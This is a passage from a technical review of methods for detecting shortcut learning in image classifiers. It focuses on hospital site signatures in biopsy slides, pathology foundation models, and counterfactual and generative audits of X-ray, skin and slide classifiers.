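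Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with 18 kinds of planted dependency, without giving it a list of options. Its answers improved from round to round and were better than those from versions without the self-check. Some of the dependencies were deliberately unnatural, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit, so the agent couldn't rely on common sense alone. The agent also found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, a detector used for driving, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians.

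This is a better model of a developer's work than a multiple-choice survey, because the agent has to think of the cue itself and then test it. But the agent is told to look for a dependency, and every model in the benchmark has one. The dependencies are also simpler than learned shortcuts. The researchers built each model from two detectors, one for the object and one for the cue, and lowered the score when the cue was missing. The agent uses real and generated pictures but not activation maximisation, so its success is stronger evidence for automated searching in general than for synthetic class images.

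In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) split the activity of a chest X-ray model into separate features and had AI agents look at the real X-rays that most activated each one. The researchers told the agents that the task was about shortcuts, but gave them only general descriptions of the kinds of cue to expect. They then trained the model not to rely on the features the agents had marked as spurious. The model's accuracy on the patient group where it had done worst rose about as far as it could. The agents must therefore have marked the features that mattered, at least in this case, where the researchers had set up the shortcut themselves.

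AI models used to interpret synthetic images also rely on shortcuts. *SpurLens* (2025) measures how much the answers of language models that read images depend on objects that often appear with the one being asked about. Its measurements agreed closely with ones based on human labels. A model with this weakness might report a sled in a blurry synthetic image because the image contains snow. Using several different AI models, or checking each reported cue with an insertion test, would reduce the risk.

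### A test with unsuspecting reviewers

Researchers could test whether people can spot a shortcut nobody told them about by combining Casper's images with unsuspecting reviewers like Adebayo's. They would train many classifiers, planting a shortcut in half of them, and ask each reviewer whether a model is ready for use and why. They wouldn't list possible answers or mention shortcuts. Each reviewer would judge only one model, because anyone who has found one planted cue will look for another.

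Some reviewers would see only the model's predictions, and others would also see heatmaps, the highest- and lowest-scoring real images, or synthetic class images. Assessors who don't know which model a reviewer saw would decide whether the reviewer's answer named the cue. None of the real images should be an exception to the shortcut, because supporters expect synthesis to help most when there are no exceptions.

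The study would need about 750 reviewers, fewer than Casper and colleagues recruited. This assumes that 30% of reviewers would object to a shortcut model after seeing only its predictions, and 50% after seeing its synthetic images. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold would require about 93 reviewers in each of eight groups, one for each combination of four kinds of material and two kinds of model.

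Suitable medical models would be easy to make. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* adds small squares and diffuse noise to chest X-rays and skin images. It varies how closely each cue follows the diagnosis in training and makes the cue equally common in both classes for testing. The squares resemble hospital tags, and the noise imitates the effects of scanners and scanning protocols, so one study could cover a cue that people can point to and one that they can't.

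Supporters of synthetic class images would be right if reviewers who saw the images were clearly more likely to name the cue than the other groups, and seldom objected to the clean models. If these reviewers objected more often to both the clean models and the models with a shortcut, the images would only be making people suspicious. AI reviewers could take the same test, as long as their instructions also didn't mention shortcuts.

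## Does the method work on biopsy slides?

A laboratory's mark on a biopsy slide is a standard example of what synthetic class images could catch, but most of the evidence about these images comes from photographs of everyday objects. The method might carry over, since a slide classifier is a neural network and its class score has a gradient. However, most of what a laboratory leaves on a slide is not a recognisable object like a fork or a carrot, and most slide classifiers don't process a slide as a single image.

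### What a laboratory leaves on a slide

Some traces are easy to see, such as pen marks that pathologists draw on the glass to mark a region, text or calibration marks in the scan, and the folds that sometimes form in thin tissue. Other traces cover the whole slide. The usual stain combines haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, with eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. The exact colours depend on the recipe and the time the tissue spends in each dye. Freezing tissue leaves different flaws from preserving it in formalin and wax. Scanners differ in calibration and magnification, and compressing the image file adds faint patterns.

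In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) measured how reliably such traces identify a hospital. Their slides came from more than 3,000 patients across six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with contributions from many hospitals. For each cancer, they trained a network to recognise which hospital had supplied a slide. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect. A network given only clinical details, such as the patient's age and the tumour's stage, averaged 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of the slide-trained networks' success.

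Stain normalisation, which shifts the colours of every slide towards a common standard, did not remove the signature. The average AUC for recognising the hospital stayed above 0.85 with every version tested. Normalisation made the hospitals' colours more alike but had little effect on texture, meaning how the brightness of each pixel relates to that of its neighbours.

A network that can recognise which hospital a slide came from may not use that information to make a diagnosis. Howard and colleagues therefore trained models to predict 58 characteristics, including mutations, ancestry and survival, and tested each model in two ways. The ordinary test allowed slides from the same hospital in both the training and the test data, while the stricter test kept all of a hospital's slides in one or the other.

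A model that recognises only the hospital should do well in the ordinary test but score about 0.5, or chance, in the stricter one. Some of the real results looked much like this:

| What the model predicted | AUC, hospitals shared | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RNF43 mutation, colorectal cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |
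| ALK gene fusion, squamous lung cancer | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Three-year survival without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |

Of the 56 characteristics that models could predict in the ordinary test, 51 had a lower AUC in the stricter one, and 20 were no longer detectable. Across all 58 characteristics, AUC fell by only 0.069 on average. Predictions with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade, barely changed.

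The stricter test can exaggerate the problem. An AUC of 0.404 is worse than guessing, which suggests that chance or an uneven split contributed to that result. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that some mutations were rare enough for chance to affect the results, and that keeping hospitals apart can hide a real biological link found at only one of them. But they found similar effects in a more controlled experiment on slides from a single hospital. They gave some slides an artificial staining fault and trained a network to pick out a target group of 23 slides from 69. When every target slide had the fault, the network identified the group perfectly, and its AUC was still at least 0.934 after stain correction.

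Models that predict BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer did about as well in the stricter test, which keeps training and test hospitals separate, as in the ordinary one. But the stricter test does not expose shortcuts in the tissue itself, and the University of Warwick gives BRAF as an example of such a shortcut.

### Foundation models keep the signature

Many newer slide classifiers use a pathology *foundation model*, a large network trained on a vast collection of slide images without diagnoses. This network turns each small image into a list of numbers. The developer freezes the network's weights and trains a much smaller classifier on the lists.

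*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten public models and found that all of them strongly represented the source hospital. The hospital was easier to predict from the lists than the cancer type was. When classifiers built on these models got the cancer type wrong, the study traced the errors to images of other classes from the same hospital. So the classifiers were at least partly using the hospital's signature.

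*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises the same study and a later one. In the earlier study, a classifier could identify the hospital with 93 to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten models. The study also computed a robustness index, which compares how strongly biology and the hospital influence which images a model treats as similar. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, meaning that biology had slightly more influence. The later study, by Kömen and colleagues, tested 20 models and found none fully robust. Models with more training data tended to do better, but even correcting both the stain and the lists of numbers did not eliminate the loss of performance between hospitals. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrained ten models to make them more robust and tested them on slides from 34 medical centres.

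Networks can pick up site signatures without being trained to recognise hospitals. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks with the same structure on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from the first network, trained only on non-medical pictures, identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from the second, trained to classify cancer types on TCGA slides, reached more than 86%. Training on cancer types may simply have made the second network's features better at describing tissue in general, but it clearly did not remove information about the hospital.

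This makes an unnoticed shortcut more likely. A developer who builds on a frozen model starts with lists of numbers that already differ by hospital. If most of the tumour slides come from one hospital, the small classifier can use those differences to predict tumours. The developer can train another small classifier to predict the hospital from the same lists. That would show whether the hospital information is available, but not whether the diagnostic classifier uses it.

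### Why slides are hard to synthesise

A scanned slide can contain billions of pixels, so software cuts it into small squares called *tiles*. The foundation model turns each tile into a list of numbers, and a final classifier pools the lists into one score for the slide. The TCGA slides in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 13,000 tiles each. With tiles of 256 by 256 pixels and three colour values per pixel, each slide contains about 2.6 billion numbers, or 17,000 times as many as each image that Tagade and Rumbelow synthesised.

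The size of the slide may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In a common kind of pooling, the slide's score is a weighted average of the scores of its tiles:

slide score = a₁·s₁ + a₂·s₂ + a₃·s₃ + …

Here s is a tile's score and a is its *attention weight*, which another small network computes. The weights add up to 1, so the slide's score is a weighted average of its tiles' scores and can't exceed the highest of them. No slide can therefore score higher than one made entirely of copies of the highest-scoring tile, and a program can find the highest possible score for "tumour" by searching for that single tile.

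That tile can be misleading, though, because it doesn't show how much weight the model would give it among other tiles. Suppose a tile of pen ink scores 10 and a tile of tumour cells scores 4. The search would produce ink. But if the model gives the ink only 1% of the weight on a real slide and the tumour cells the other 99%, the slide scores 4.06, barely more than it would without the ink. Now suppose the ink scores 3, the tumour cells 4 and benign tissue −2, and the model gives ink 90% of the weight wherever it appears. The search would produce tumour cells and no ink. Yet adding ink to a benign slide would raise its score from −2 to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−2) = 2.5, which would change the diagnosis if the model classifies slides scoring above 0 as tumour.

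A developer could reduce this problem by searching for one tile to place among the tiles of many real slides, so that the score takes the attention weights into account. The method would then no longer be data-free. The software also usually discards areas without tissue before cutting the tiles, so pen marks on bare glass may never reach the model.

With a frozen foundation model, it is easy to find the list of numbers that maximises the final classifier's output but hard to turn that list into a picture. If the classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, the best list of a given length points in the same direction as the weights, as in the earlier model with cell shape and a mark. However, the foundation model may not produce that list for any image. A program can instead follow the gradient back to the pixels, which brings back the noise and odd patterns of ordinary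 activation maximisation. It can also use a generator to draw a picture from the list, but the generator may draw plausible tissue for a list that no real tissue would produce.

Stain differences are also hard to identify because they have no edges or location. If a synthetic tumour tile looked slightly pinker than tissue usually does, a pathologist would have to decide whether the classifier, the search or the generator had caused it. In Casper and colleagues' survey, the planted styles, which also covered the whole picture, were the cues that no synthesis method helped people find. Some methods may even remove evidence of a shortcut. Tagade and Rumbelow's penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses fine texture, and texture was the part of the site signature that stain correction left almost unchanged.

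### Images built from scratch

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* tried activation maximisation on both medical and everyday images. The method proved difficult to use on medical images, and the remedies proposed in the thesis did not work. On everyday images, it gave useful hints about shortcuts. For example, the synthetic images for "llama" and "zebra" contained patterns like wire mesh and wooden slats, presumably because many of the training photographs showed animals behind fences in zoos.

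One likely reason is that viewers can recognise the outline of a zebra against a fence, whereas tissue has no standard outline and can look much the same in any orientation. The usual constraints also come from experience with photographs. Favouring smooth areas works for an image of a lemon but may blur the details of a cell nucleus that pathologists need to see.

The biopsy example in Leap Labs' documentation is hypothetical. It describes what a developer could find, but doesn't name a slide classifier whose synthetic image for cancer revealed a laboratory's mark before deployment. The successful medical audits described below began with real images, so they don't provide such a case either.

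### Editing X-rays and skin images

A *counterfactual image* is a copy of a real image that a program has altered to change a classifier's prediction. As in activation maximisation, the classifier's output guides the changes, but most of the original image remains, so a viewer can compare the two versions. RoentMod, by contrast, adds a disease that the user names. The review *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) lists an early method that combines counterfactual images with activation maximisation, the cycle-consistent activation maximisation of Katzmann and colleagues. In general, cycle consistency means that changing an image towards another class and back again should restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

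In 2020, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a model representative of those in dozens of published studies, then made small variations on it, eventually auditing hundreds of models. The models seemed accurate but did worse on X-rays from new sources. To look for the reason, the researchers used image generators and heatmaps. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, these pointed to the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the tokens that mark the left or right side of the body.

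The researchers could recognise a token or a corner without a radiologist's help. The drop in performance is good evidence that the models relied on something that did not carry over to new hospitals, but it doesn't show how much each cue contributed. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee also warn that testing on outside data is not enough to ensure that a model relies on signs of disease.

The group's later audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), is closer to the problem of stain colour. It examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions, including two from smartphone apps. For each classifier, the group trained image generators to turn a real image into two versions, one that the classifier judged benign and one that it judged malignant. They designed the training to discourage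 changes that didn't affect the classifier's output.

Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which. They recorded any differences they noticed, in their own words if necessary. The most common difference was that one lesion was darker, and most of the classifiers treated a darker lesion as more likely to be melanoma, as dermatologists do. But the dermatologists also found differences in the surrounding skin, including hair, brown spots and a pink tint. For one classifier, they noted a pinker background in 42% of the pairs.

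To check the effect of the pink tint, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 real images and reran all five classifiers. This is much like an insertion test for a cue that covers the whole image. The results agreed with what the dermatologists had seen. Making images pinker shifted predictions towards benign for DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, and towards malignant for Scanoma, one of the apps. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. A pink tint can come from the lighting or the camera's colour balance, and in Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), DeGrave calls such associations spurious.

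So people can find a diffuse colour cue without being told about it, at least when they are experts comparing two versions of the same image. A synthetic class image built from scratch has no other version to compare it with. It can be compared with the synthetic image for the other class, but this is harder because the tumour and benign images may differ in every respect.

The evidence is weaker for the other cues. DeGrave and colleagues could change an image's colour reliably, but they had no comparable way to add or remove most of the other features the dermatologists noticed. They also couldn't always tell what a change represented. A darker background, for example, might mean darker skin or dimmer lighting. They acknowledge that the audit provides little information about features that rarely appear in the images, such as patches. The audit could therefore easily miss a rare mark. Synthesis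 from scratch may be better at finding such marks than at revealing a tint.

### Editing slides

Researchers have since adapted the same approach to pathology. *CPathOGen* (2026) describes MoPaDi, which connects a diffusion model to a slide classifier and edits the tissue towards a chosen prediction. It can work with classifiers that pool many tiles. *SCALE* (2026) also starts from real tissue, and includes a check on whether the finished picture has the intended effect:

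1. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each tile's list of numbers as a combination of a few recurring visual patterns, describes the tissue.
2. The program picks the pattern most strongly associated with the target label, for example, "HPV-positive" for a tumour that the human papillomavirus has caused.
3. It strengthens that pattern in the tile's list of numbers, and a diffusion model draws tissue to match.
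4. The new tissue goes back through the same foundation model and slide classifier, and the program measures how far the probability of the target label has changed.

The last step would catch a picture that looks convincing but has no effect on the classifier. The second step could still pick a site signature, though. Howard and colleagues found that the share of HPV-positive head and neck cancers differed between the hospitals in TCGA. In a collection like that, the pattern most strongly associated with HPV could be one hospital's stain. A pathologist would need to recognise the stain in the edited tissue, which should be easier with the original beside it.

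Kim and colleagues used similar tools to build a large catalogue of such patterns from TCGA slides and the Virchow2 foundation model. Two pathologists named patterns by looking at the real tiles that activated them most and at generated tiles in which a pattern became steadily stronger. Kim and colleagues then audited a classifier that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. Removing the five most influential patterns changed the classifier's output from "tumour" to "normal" for more than 80% of 1,000 tiles. The two most influential patterns showed recognisable cancer cells, the second together with immune cells, so this part of the audit found evidence that the classifier relies on medically relevant features rather than a shortcut.

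They also planted a shortcut by training another tumour classifier on tiles in which tissue folds usually accompanied normal tissue. The classifier detected 99% of tumours when folds followed the same pattern in testing, but only 61% when they accompanied tumours instead. Suppressing the patterns for folds raised the figure to 95% without retraining. This is strong evidence that the catalogue contained the cue and that the classifier relied on it. However, the researchers had chosen the cue themselves, so nobody had to discover it. They also report only the share of tumours detected, which can rise even if the classifier mistakes more normal tissue for cancer.

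The catalogue could miss a faint site signature, because its patterns account for a little over 80% of the variation in the foundation model's numbers and the rest might include subtle differences between scanners. A developer could check by trying to predict the hospital from the remaining variation. If the predictions were accurate, a developer who inspected only the catalogue's patterns could miss part of the signature.

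Experts can recognise a feature in the synthetic images without knowing whether it is a reliable sign of what the model predicts. Kim and colleagues audited a model that predicts mutations in EGFR, a gene that affects the choice of lung cancer treatment. The two most influential patterns showed "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the hollow centres of glands. Pathologists could recognise the shape, and both patterns were more common in tumours with the mutation, but the correlations across 530 patients were only 0.19 and 0.33. The researchers say that hobnailing still needs confirmation in other groups of patients.

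Hobnailing could be a direct effect of the mutation or a feature of a tumour subtype in which the mutation is common. Shahamatdar and colleagues (2024) found a case of the second kind in lung cancer, where models that seemed to distinguish EGFR from KRAS mutations were relying on the link between mutations and tumour subtype. Finding out which explanation is right for hobnailing would require testing the model separately within each tumour subtype, preferably on slides from hospitals outside TCGA, rather than producing better pictures of hobnailing.
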